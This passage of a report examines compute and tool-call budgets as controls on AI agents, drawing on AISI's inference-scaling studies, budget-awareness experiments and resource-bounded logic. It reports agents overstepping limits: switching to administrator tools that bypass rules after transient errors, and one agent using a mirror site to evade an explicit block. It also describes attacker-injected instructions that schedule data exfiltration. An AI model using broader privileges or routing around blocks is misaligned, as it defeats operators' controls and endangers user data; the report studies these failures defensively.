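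The defended agent completed only 21% to 31% of tasks without the recovery pool, compared with 55% to 64% with it, averaged over all strengths of each attack. The budget controls alone limited spending but let the attacker prevent most of the work. Even with the pool, an attacker who can keep interrupting a run will eventually exhaust the three attempts. The separate allowances do not fully protect the task either, because one subtask may depend on another. If the data-analysis agent's research and email were separate subtasks, an attacker who exhausted the research allowance would leave the email allowance untouched, but the email step could not begin until the research was complete.

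The guarantee on total spending holds only if the provider respects the output cap and reports usage correctly, and the attacker cannot alter the gateway or its records. The software also needs a plan for the task and a reliable way to verify each subtask. This works for an airline changing a booking, because the booking system records the change. The retail company has no record that could confirm whether the agent has found the true reason for the March returns. It could use the gateway to limit the agent's tokens, but a person would still have to judge whether the research was complete.

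## How much ability a compute budget removes

An operator who sets a budget also needs to know which tasks the agent will be unable to finish within it. The data-analysis agent might explain the March returns with 2 million tokens, need 20 million, or fail with any number. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, studied this in 2026 by giving agents much larger budgets than usual and recording when they succeeded.

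### Measuring success at every budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models, three successive generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models attempted each task in five benchmarks ten times, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs the harness told them whether each answer was right. The harness also summarized the earlier conversation when it grew too long. The paper also used AISI's existing results from 71 short hacking tasks and one long simulated attack, with budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens.

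They did not need a separate run for each budget. They recorded how many tokens an agent had used when it first succeeded, which shows whether it would have finished under a smaller cap. For tasks with a right answer, the success rate at budget b is:

S(b) = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ b)

N is the number of runs, and sᵢ is 1 if run i eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. κᵢ is the number of tokens used before the first success, and 1(κᵢ ≤ b) is 1 if κᵢ is within the budget b and 0 otherwise.

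Suppose the retail company runs its agent five times, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. The agent succeeds after 400,000 tokens in one run, 2 million in another and 12 million in a third, and fails in the other two. Its success rate is 60% at 50 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 20% at 1 million. A cap of 10 million tokens therefore lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points, from 60% to 40%.

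This method assumes that the agent would behave the same way under a smaller budget, but an agent that knew its limit might change its plan. The scoring is also lenient, because a run counts as a success if any of its answers is right, even if the agent later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

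### What larger budgets added

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. Many older models stopped improving early in a run, so evaluators could cap budgets without missing much. Models released from November 2025 onward could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. For about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget was above 10 million tokens.

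Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) describes the same pattern. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, cutting the budget from 50 million to 25 million tokens would lower the success rate by as much as cutting it from 4 million to 2 million, but would save over ten times as many tokens.

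The gains varied widely between the five benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues ran themselves. The table compares their budgets with the highest that other evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
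| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics, using code | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Answers to medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro partly reflect their large starting budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on these software tasks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain differed greatly between models. The clearest case of a budget making little difference is HealthBench, where 625 times as many tokens added almost nothing.

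### Long tasks fail first

A fixed budget affects long tasks most because they usually take more tokens. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve it, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organization that measures AI agents' abilities. Tasks that would take people longer generally needed more tokens, though with considerable variation.

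In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a Gemini model solving puzzles used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest solution. Its wrong answers often had token counts near the top of its range. A model may therefore be able to handle every step of a problem but run out of tokens before the last one.

AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, requires an agent to break into a company's network and steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a cap of 2.5 million would have stopped all of them from finishing. They might still have completed earlier steps, such as stealing passwords.

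A budget of this size costs little. In AISI's March tests, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A token cap set by the company running an agent can block a long attack, but the price of tokens would not deter an attacker who pays for them.

AISI also measured the effect on time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For the best models on its hacking tasks, the 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Twenty times the budget therefore gave seven times the horizon. If the horizon h grows as a power α of the budget b, then:

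h ∝ bᵅ, where α = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

Doubling the budget would lengthen the horizon by about 57%, and doubling the horizon would take about 2.9 times as many tokens. Cutting the budget by 95%, from 50 million to 2.5 million tokens, would shorten the horizon by about 86%. These figures are based on two rounded results, so they are a poor guide to budgets outside that range.

AISI gives another exponent, 0.7 to 1.0, for how the tokens a task needs grow with the time it takes a human. Its examples do not seem to fit that range. It says a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. With an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, an hour-long task should need only 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. A thousandfold increase implies an exponent of about 1.7.

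The figures are closer if the exponent describes how time grows with tokens, because an hour-long task would then need 60 to 350 times as many tokens. *Think Fast* (2026) found a relationship of that kind when it measured the difficulty of problems that models could solve without writing out their reasoning. A tenfold increase in difficulty measured in reasoning tokens corresponded to about a sevenfold increase measured in human time. AISI describes the work behind its exponent as forthcoming, so operators should not yet use that exponent to convert hours into token budgets.

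### Newer models lose more to the same cap

Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed cap holds back more of their ability. AISI found that the trend in the best models' time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An operator who tests each new model under the same small cap will underestimate how quickly the models' latent ability is growing. Raising the cap later could produce a larger jump in ability than those tests suggested.

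McFadyen and colleagues found that this growth came mainly from solving new tasks and succeeding more reliably. In four of the six benchmarks, newer models also used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve, but this effect was less consistent.

### Cases where a larger budget added little

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which government AI institutes from several countries had two unnamed open models attempt 40 difficult hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode, ten times each. The researchers compared budgets of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, but had no results for one model on Cybench with the larger budget. On both benchmarks, additional tokens brought little improvement even before the budget reached 1 million.

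Reaching a compute limit is weak evidence that the limit caused an agent's failure. One model reached the 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the budget hardly changed its success rate. In 55% of its runs, the model repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. A lower cap would have saved money without removing much ability.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared AI agents' performance in cyberattack and defence. The agents attempted 39 Cybench challenges and used recorded security logs to answer 31 questions about simulated intrusions. Raising the spending cap from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge increased the success rate on the attacks by 18.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.3 for DeepSeek v4 Flash.

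Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score on the defensive questions only from 73.0% to 73.9%, though its tool calls rose from 4,450 to 4,938. The researchers explain that extra money lets an attacking agent explore further and recover from false starts, while an investigating agent often spends it on more searches after missing the key evidence.

Attack and defence do not always differ in this way. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on defence when its cap rose from $0.80 to $2.10, but only 2.6 on attack. The defensive test also limited each run to 250 messages. DeepSeek v4 Flash reached that limit in 8 of 93 runs with the smaller budget and 14 of 93 with the larger one, so the limit may have prevented it from using the extra money.

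The defensive questions had been public for years, and some models could answer many of them without looking at the logs. Claude Opus 4.8 earned half of the points from the questions alone. If it remembered some answers from training, recalling them would have taken almost no compute, which would make a larger budget look less useful than it would be in a new investigation.

On HealthBench, the agents answered medical questions without tools, and a language model graded the answers against criteria written by doctors. All six models stopped improving within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge they needed, or that the grading or the simple harness may have hidden improvements.

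### What makes extra compute useful

AISI expects larger budgets to help most when an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, and a hacking agent can see whether an attack worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no tools, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the harness reported whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when it did not.

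The agent also has to use what it learns, which the model that kept repeating its reasoning failed to do. A larger budget helps only if the old one was too small for the task and no other limit stops the agent first. The data-analysis agent can check its totals against the database but has no comparable way to test whether late parcels caused the returns, so more tokens would probably improve its calculations more than its explanation.

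A lower token cap could stop some runs that would have succeeded, even if agents that use more tokens do not succeed more often overall. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that higher token use was not associated with more success in programming tasks. In *SREGym* (2026), which tests agents on system failures, Codex used the most tokens but succeeded less often than Claude Code. These comparisons measure how many tokens agents chose to use, so they do not show what a cap would prevent. Agents may use more tokens because a task is harder or because a poor strategy wastes them.

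Extra compute can improve agents' scores, but METR (2026) argues that on most current tasks, those scores level off sooner than people's as spending rises.

### Many short runs instead of one long run

A cap on each run may remove little ability if someone can start more runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total token budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on a pass-or-fail version of HealthBench. On the other three benchmarks, the gain was between 3 and 6 percentage points.

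Ten short runs beat one long run on those three benchmarks only when the total budget was at least several million tokens. Each run needed enough tokens to make progress on its own. A small cap per run therefore does more to prevent a long hacking attack than to keep someone from getting an expert answer, unless a new run can continue where the last one stopped.

The person starting the runs also has to recognize which one succeeded. This is easy when a program can test the answers but harder when ten medical answers all sound plausible. Where testing is easy, the operator needs to limit the user's total compute as well as the compute for each run.

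*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks, agents improved quickly at first but eventually did worse than separate attempts using the same number of tokens. The researchers used the point where progress slowed to decide when to start a new session. If an operator applied the same rule, a lower cap per run might improve the results.

### Harmful acts that need few tokens

A compute budget limits the length of a task, which has little to do with how much harm the task can cause. In another part of the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, one task was to post a set of tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password. A careful agent would leave that tweet out, but a careless one would reveal the password in the course of its assigned task, using almost no extra compute.

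A budget of 2.5 million tokens would do little to restrict a short harmful act by the data-analysis agent, as the table shows. The first two token counts are assumptions, and the third is AISI's minimum for the simulated network attack.

| Task | Tokens needed | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Email customer records to an outside address | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Explain the March returns | 2 million | 80% |
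| Complete AISI's simulated attack | At least 30 million | At least 1,200% |

The budget would stop the simulated attack and allow the useful analysis, but it would also allow the agent to send the harmful email 500 times. A budget small enough to prevent the email would also prevent nearly all useful work. The company would need a different restriction, such as a list of approved recipients.

A smaller budget can still reduce accidents by giving the agent fewer chances to cause them. Suppose each tool call has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm. The chance of at least one harmful call is then about 18% in a run of 200 calls and 2% in a run of 20. But the shorter run also does less work, and it gives little protection against an attacker's instruction in the first file the agent reads.

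Budgets can also make other restrictions more effective when getting around them takes many tokens. Seah and colleagues removed the tool for running Python programs but left Python installed. The agents could still run it from the shell, and their success rates fell only slightly, but on Intercode one model's token use rose about 13-fold and the other's about 120-fold. Some of this increase may have come from the prompt, which still listed the removed tool as available.

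An agent with a tight token budget might not have had enough tokens for that workaround. The same budget would do little to stop an agent from getting around OpenCode's Plan mode, because that takes a single shell command.

### Spending caps when prices fall

A spending cap allows more work each year if the price of that work falls. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites estimates by the research organization Epoch AI that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The paper's own median estimate is a factor of 73 for the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests. Another way of averaging the paper's data gives 27 without an unusual group of results and 32,000 with it, so the rate is very uncertain.

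Even a much slower fall would quickly weaken a cap. If prices fall by a factor of f each year, then after t years a cap of B dollars buys what B × fᵗ dollars buy today. If prices fell fivefold each year, $10 would buy after two years what $250 bought at the start. The operator would have to lower the cap to $0.40 to keep the original limit on the amount of work.

Suppose $10 buys 2.5 million tokens today. After two years, it would buy 62.5 million tokens from a model of the same ability. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models' 80% time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A $10 cap that prevents most day-long attacks today could therefore allow them in two years, even if nobody changes it.

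Operators may not see such a large fall. Ruiloba Portilla follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while a company that always buys the newest model may keep paying high prices. A lower price per token also does not guarantee a lower cost per completed task, which depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. In *OpenRUA* (2026), which tested agents that control robots, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of three models but the highest cost per successful task, at $93.30 compared with $18.90 and $11.20 for the other two.

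Falling prices don't weaken a token cap, but better training can. *FC-SWE* (2026) trained a programming agent to learn from failed attempts. Before training, the agent needed an estimated 13.57 million tokens per task to solve 60% of tasks, counting repeated attempts. Afterwards it needed 5.08 million, so the same token budget would cover more than twice as many tasks.

Operators therefore need to check what a cap allows whenever they change models. A full test can take a lot of compute. Jorgensen and colleagues describe one that requires five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. They found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but it was still hard to predict which new tasks a model could solve.

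## How agents behave when calls fail or budgets run low

McFadyen and colleagues assume that an agent works the same way under any cap when they estimate what a smaller budget prevents. But the effect of a limit also depends on how the agent responds to it. Suppose two data-analysis agents each have 200 tool calls to study the March returns and email a summary to the finance team. One can see how many calls it has left, so it stops querying the database with ten remaining, writes up what it has found and sends it. The other can't see its count and is still comparing products when the harness refuses its 201st call, so the team never receives its summary.

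### Showing an agent its remaining calls

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this information helps. The main tests used questions that take persistent web research to answer. Each agent had one tool for searching and another for reading whole pages, each with its own budget, usually 100 uses. A run ended when the agent gave an answer or used up either budget.

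Some agents had no information about their budget. For the others, the harness added a line after every tool result showing how many searches and page reads they had used and how many remained. The opening prompt also advised these agents to send three to five varied queries at once when at least 70% of the budget was left, and a single focused query when 10% to 30% was left. The experiment therefore tests the counts and the advice together, and the counts alone might help less.

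Liu and colleagues also tried the method on customer-service tasks and software repairs, where one budget covered all tool calls. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed.

| Task and model | Budget | Without the balance | With the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 uses of each tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 uses of each tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
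| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 calls | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 calls | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 calls | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70 calls | 63.0% | 70.0% |

Seeing the balance helped more under the tighter budget in all three kinds of task. The software agents with a cap of 50 used about 46 calls on average whether or not they could see their balance, so many must have come close to the limit. Those that could see it solved 50% more tasks, presumably because fewer ran out of calls before finishing a repair. Agents that couldn't see it needed 60 calls to do nearly as well.

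The web-research agents, by contrast, stopped too early. With 100 uses of each tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 14 searches and one or two page reads before it gave up or settled for a plausible answer, and it never reached the limit. The gains here were only 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions, and some were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

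With a more elaborate harness, the agent used much more of the same cap. The harness had it keep a checklist and, after each proposed answer, decide whether to accept the answer, keep working or start again, depending on the remaining budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 12.6% to 24.6%, but it now made 87 searches per question, and the cost rose from about 10 cents to $1.10. An operator who sets a generous cap because agents never get near it could see a similar jump in costs after a harness update.

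### Dividing one budget among six problems

An agent that can see its remaining budget may still use it poorly. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models sets of six problems, with one shared budget per set. Each set contained three problems that usually take little reasoning, two that take more and one that takes the most. The problems covered mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Models earned one point per correct answer and could skip problems.

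In one version, models worked without tools, and the budget limited the tokens they produced. In the other, it limited actions that did computation, such as running a program, and the harness showed the agent how many it had left. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a cap, so the limit was similarly tight for every model relative to its normal use.

The researchers also needed to know how well each model could have done. They ran it on every problem alone, at five budget levels and five times per level, and recorded how often it succeeded. A program then tried every way of assigning those levels to the six problems and picked the best:

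max Σₚ qₚ(bₚ), subject to Σₚ bₚ ≤ B

Here bₚ is the budget for problem p and can be zero, and qₚ(bₚ) is the model's success rate on that problem alone with that budget. B is the shared budget. The table gives the number of correct answers out of six for agents with tools, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | 20% budget, agent's own split | 20% budget, best split | 80% budget, agent's own split | 80% budget, best split |
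|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Hy-3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Under the same relative cap, Qwen3.7-Max lost less than half a correct answer to poor allocation, while Hy-3 lost almost two. Hy-3 did no better with four times the budget. Without tools, the six models lost an average of 1.16 correct answers. The longer prompt explains little of this loss, since two models did about one percentage point worse when they saw all six problems but had to solve only one than when they saw that problem alone.

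The best split is a demanding standard because it relies on knowing beforehand which problems a model can solve with little of the budget. It also looks somewhat better than it would be in practice, because it is chosen as the highest of several success rates, each based on five attempts. An equal split needs no such knowledge. Among models without tools, it beat the model's own split at the 80% budget for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, and for four according to its results section. That comparison favors the equal split, since it counts a problem as solved if any of the 25 solo attempts succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

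Wang and colleagues looked at problems that the best split of the budget would have covered but the agents missed. With the 20% budget, four of the six models most often missed these problems because they had spent their actions on others. With the 80% budget, four models most often missed them by stopping after partial progress, although they had solved the same problems when given each one separately. GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never substantially changed strategy in response to new evidence, while the other four models did so in 38% to 63% of runs.

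The order of the problems also mattered, although the researchers had shuffled it. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first. Under the 20% budget, models used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, when an equal share would have been about 17%. If the analyst asked her agent to explain the returns for six product lines, the last line might get the least attention, even if its returns had risen most.

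It can help to try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. When the researchers had three models follow this rule, programming scores rose for all three, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rising from 2.6 to 4.1. Results in the other subjects were mixed, and Hy-3's score in abstract reasoning fell from 1.2 to 0.5. The researchers suggest that the rule works when a quick attempt shows whether more work will help, as running a program's tests does. The rule would probably suit the six product lines, because a quick count for each shows where returns rose.

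### Stronger tools after an error

An agent whose call fails can retry it, give up or look for another tool. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents use a more powerful tool than a task requires. They wrote 544 simulated scenarios, each with six tools that could all complete the task. Three of the tools had narrow privileges, and the other three had broader ones, such as administrator access or the ability to skip a safety check.

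Each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the agent's first call and worked on the second. The broad tools always worked. The researchers counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool within five turns while at least one narrow tool remained untried.

In one scenario, a user asked an agent running Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent called the ordinary enrolment tool and received a message to retry because the service was momentarily unreachable. It then switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, although two other ordinary tools were available.

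Small open models did this most often, with rates of 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Agents used administrator access or skipped a check more often than they extended an action to users or systems outside the task.

Failed calls led to most of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices. It picked a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, or about 1%. In another 48, it switched to one after one or two narrow tools had failed, which brought the total to nearly 10%. Yang and colleagues report the same pattern for several other models.

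The researchers tried to lower the rate with a prompt and with training, and training worked better. The prompt told agents to prefer narrow tools and to retry at the same level before using a broader one. It lowered the rate, but it helped less once tools had begun to fail. For the training, the researchers first trained models on examples of careful tool choice. They then rewarded them with 1 point for finishing with narrow tools and 0.3 for using a broad tool only after trying all the narrow ones, and deducted a point for using one sooner. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests.

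A rate of 27% is still more than one task in four. The training also used the same pattern of errors as the test, so it may help less when tools fail in other ways. General safety training was no substitute: after one such course, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The model had learned to refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from choosing the least powerful tool for a harmless one.

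### Blocking one of several routes

These results suggest that blocking one permitted route can lead an agent to use a more powerful one that is still open. Suppose the data-analysis agent has a database tool that can only read the orders, and the company limits it to ten queries a minute. The agent also has a shell on a server where someone has saved a database password with full rights. The eleventh query returns "try again in a minute", which resembles the temporary errors in Yang and colleagues' scenarios. If the agent uses the password to log in from the shell instead of waiting, it escapes the rate limit and can change every table.

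This is an inference, because the scenarios never included a deliberate refusal. A message such as "permission denied" might lead an agent to stop or ask for help. But explicit prohibitions do not always work. In *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026), researchers had agents process large public datasets and blocked websites that held the answers or models trained on them. An agent that tried to open one was told not to circumvent the block. In one of 60 runs, an agent using GLM 5.3 Flash noted that Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, was blocked. It then used a mirror site to download a model that it knew was trained partly on the test data.

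The researchers extended their blocklist and repeated the run. One case in 60 does not show how common such workarounds are, especially because the audit also counted a run as clean when the agent looked for the answers but failed to get them.

An operator who limits a narrow tool should check what else the agent could use for the same purpose, and remove or limit that as well. The harness can also retry after temporary errors, so the model does not have to choose a response. A deliberate refusal should return a message that identifies it as deliberate, rather than fail silently.

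### Programs that outlast the budget

Sonthalia and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents could replace expensive model calls with cheaper methods. They gave each agent a repetitive job covering 2.6 to 5.6 million items, such as judging how well a product matches a shopper's search. The agent had 10 hours, a graphics processor and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and reused input counting a tenth. It could check its remaining time and tokens at any point.

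The token budget was far too small for the agent to judge each item itself. The product-search job had 2.62 million items, so the budget came to about two tokens per item. When the researchers used GLM 5.3 Flash to judge items one at a time, 5 million tokens covered only 9,412 of them. An agent had to build a program or train a small model to do the rest. The total number of tokens used is then:

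C = C_build + N × c_run

C_build is the number of tokens the agent uses to build the program, N is the number of items, and c_run is the average number of tokens the program uses on model calls per item. The agents' programs almost never called the model, so c_run was close to zero and the total number of tokens hardly depended on N.

In the best results, Claude Opus 5 built programs for the product-search job that kept about 82% of the model's own accuracy score. The programs cost $26 on average, while asking the model about every item would have cost an estimated $17,273. On a job extracting details from product listings, its programs kept 95% of the model's score for $31 instead of $27,914.

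Most attempts were much less successful. Of 60 runs across ten models, 48 scored clearly below the same model's score when it judged items directly. In 31 runs, the agent did worse than the better of two small models the researchers had trained with a fixed script and the same number of tokens.

Some agents also managed their budgets badly. The harness stopped 21 runs because they had used all their tokens, and eight of these had not produced the required file of answers. Four of the eight were runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, it noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of samples with model calls, and ran out soon afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, read the first 49 lines of a file that had millions, concluded that there were no more, and finished with nearly all of its tokens unused.

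When the researchers repeated the 21 runs without the cutoff, a few improved greatly. Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But 47 of the 60 runs still scored clearly below the model's direct performance, so most of the weak results had other causes.

The successful runs show that a token budget limits the agent while it builds a program but does little to limit the work the program does. The study applied each program only to the supplied data, within the 10 hours, and did not test whether it would work on new data later. However, a token budget would not prevent someone from using the program again.

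A script can remain useful after the agent that wrote it has run out of calls. The data-analysis agent could spend its 200 calls on a script that sorts returns by reason, and the analyst could run it every night at almost no cost. But if an attacker's instructions led the agent to schedule a script that copies new customer records every night, that script would also keep running. To stop it, the company would need limits that apply to the script itself, such as a database login that expires when the agent's run ends, a cap on how many records that login can read, or a sandbox that ends every process the agent started.

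## Do limits remove abilities or only make permissions less useful?

When the data-analysis agent has used up its tool calls, its permissions are still on record, but it cannot use them. We could say that the budget has taken away an ability, or that the agent is still permitted to do everything it could do before and only lacks the means. Logicians have an exact definition of ability under a budget, which settles part of the question. Political philosophers have argued about much of the rest in a dispute over people who are permitted to do things they cannot afford.

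### Ability as a guaranteed result within a budget

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about, whatever everyone else does. Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources*, study a version with resource limits, called RB±ATL. One of its main expressions is:

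⟨⟨Aᵇ⟩⟩ φ U ψ

A is a group of agents, b is the amount of each resource the group may use, and U means "until". The expression is true if the group has a strategy that uses at most b of the resources, eventually makes ψ true, and keeps φ true until then. To say only that the group can reach a goal, we replace φ with ⊤, a statement that is always true.

A strategy is a rule that chooses the group's next action from everything that has happened so far. It costs at most b if the running total stays within b in every course of events that could follow from it:

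c₀ + c₁ + … + cᵢ ≤ b, for every step i

Here cⱼ is the cost of the group's action at step j. The group cannot overspend early and make up for it later.

Suppose the data-analysis agent can reach its goal only by reading the returns table, comparing the products and emailing a summary, in that order.

| Step | Cost | Running total | Within 5 units | Within 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the returns table | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
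| Compare the products | 3 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Email the summary | 1 | 5 | Yes | No |

If a is the agent and "sent" means that the finance team has the summary, then:

⟨⟨{a}⁵⟩⟩ ⊤ U sent is true

⟨⟨{a}⁴⟩⟩ ⊤ U sent is false

RB±ATL lists the actions available to each agent separately from the resources those actions use, and the budget b appears in neither list. If we read the list of available actions as the agent's permissions, all three steps are still permitted with 4 units. The agent has enough units for any one step, but it can no longer complete the sequence. In this logic, then, a smaller budget can remove an ability without removing any permissions.

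With unlimited resources, the same statements are true in RB±ATL as in ordinary ATL. This helps identify what is stopping an agent. If nobody has connected a mail service, the statement about the summary is false even with an unlimited budget, so the budget is not the obstacle.

RB±ATL can also express the ability to keep something true forever. Suppose the agent must check for fraudulent returns every hour, each check uses 1 unit of its budget, and nothing replenishes the budget. Any finite budget eventually runs out, so the agent lacks this ability whether it starts with 5 units or 5 million.

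The definition is stricter than practical ability in that an agent that succeeds in 95% of runs lacks the ability if some possible course of events makes its strategy fail. It is also looser in that an agent has the ability whenever a suitable strategy exists, even if the language model would never find it.

### When agents can replenish their budgets

The ± in RB±ATL means that actions can produce resources as well as consume them. Suppose the data-analysis agent can cancel a job it no longer needs and get 1 unit back. With 4 units, it can now send the summary if it cancels the job before sending the email. The running total is then 1, 4, 3 and 4. If it sent the email first, the total would reach 5, which the definition rules out even though cancelling the job would bring it back to 4.

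Agents can also replenish one another's resources. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, the first agent can turn one unit of resource 2 into two units of resource 1, and it needs five units of resource 1 to reach the goal. Working alone, it must start with three units of resource 1 and one of resource 2. A second agent can turn one unit of resource 1 back into one of resource 2. Together they gain one unit of resource 1 each round, so they can reach the goal from a single unit of resource 2. An operator who checked only what the first agent could do alone would underestimate what the two can do together.

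If agents can repeat a loop that leaves them with more of one resource and no less of any other, they can accumulate as much of it as they like. Alechina and colleagues' algorithm for checking abilities therefore treats that resource as unlimited from then on. A budget that agents can replenish this way does not cap their total use. The error in *Concordat* that let a parent hand out negative amounts had a similar effect, because it created tokens.

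### How hard it is to check an ability

Model checking means working out whether a statement is true in a given model of a system. The problem is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. When actions only consume resources, Alechina and colleagues have an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to:

|φ|ʳ × m

Here |φ| is the length of the statement, r is the number of resources and m is the number of transitions between states in the model. The length includes the budgets, and a budget of 200 counts as 200 symbols.

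When actions can also produce resources without limit, the problem is still decidable but much harder. Alechina and colleagues proved that it is EXPSPACE-hard, meaning the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Alechina and Logan (2018), in *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource*, cite a later result that it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time is an exponential of an exponential. With a single resource, the problem is in PSPACE, meaning the memory needed grows only polynomially.

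Small changes to the rules can make the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. In RB±ATL, an agent can always do nothing, which uses no resources. A related logic called RAL does not guarantee this, and one version of it is undecidable if only endless courses of events count. Alechina and colleagues showed that this version becomes decidable if courses of events can also end.

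For AI agents, the problem is simpler in one way, because every action takes time and no agent can produce more of it. Alechina and Logan call time a diminishing resource. If each action uses at least one unit, an agent with b units can take at most b steps, so an algorithm can search every possible run. The problem is then in PSPACE if a budget of 200 again counts as 200 symbols. A diminishing resource also makes the problem decidable when agents see only part of the system's state and remember everything they have seen, which is otherwise undecidable for three or more agents. The search can still be enormous, since its estimated size is the number of states raised to the power of the budget.

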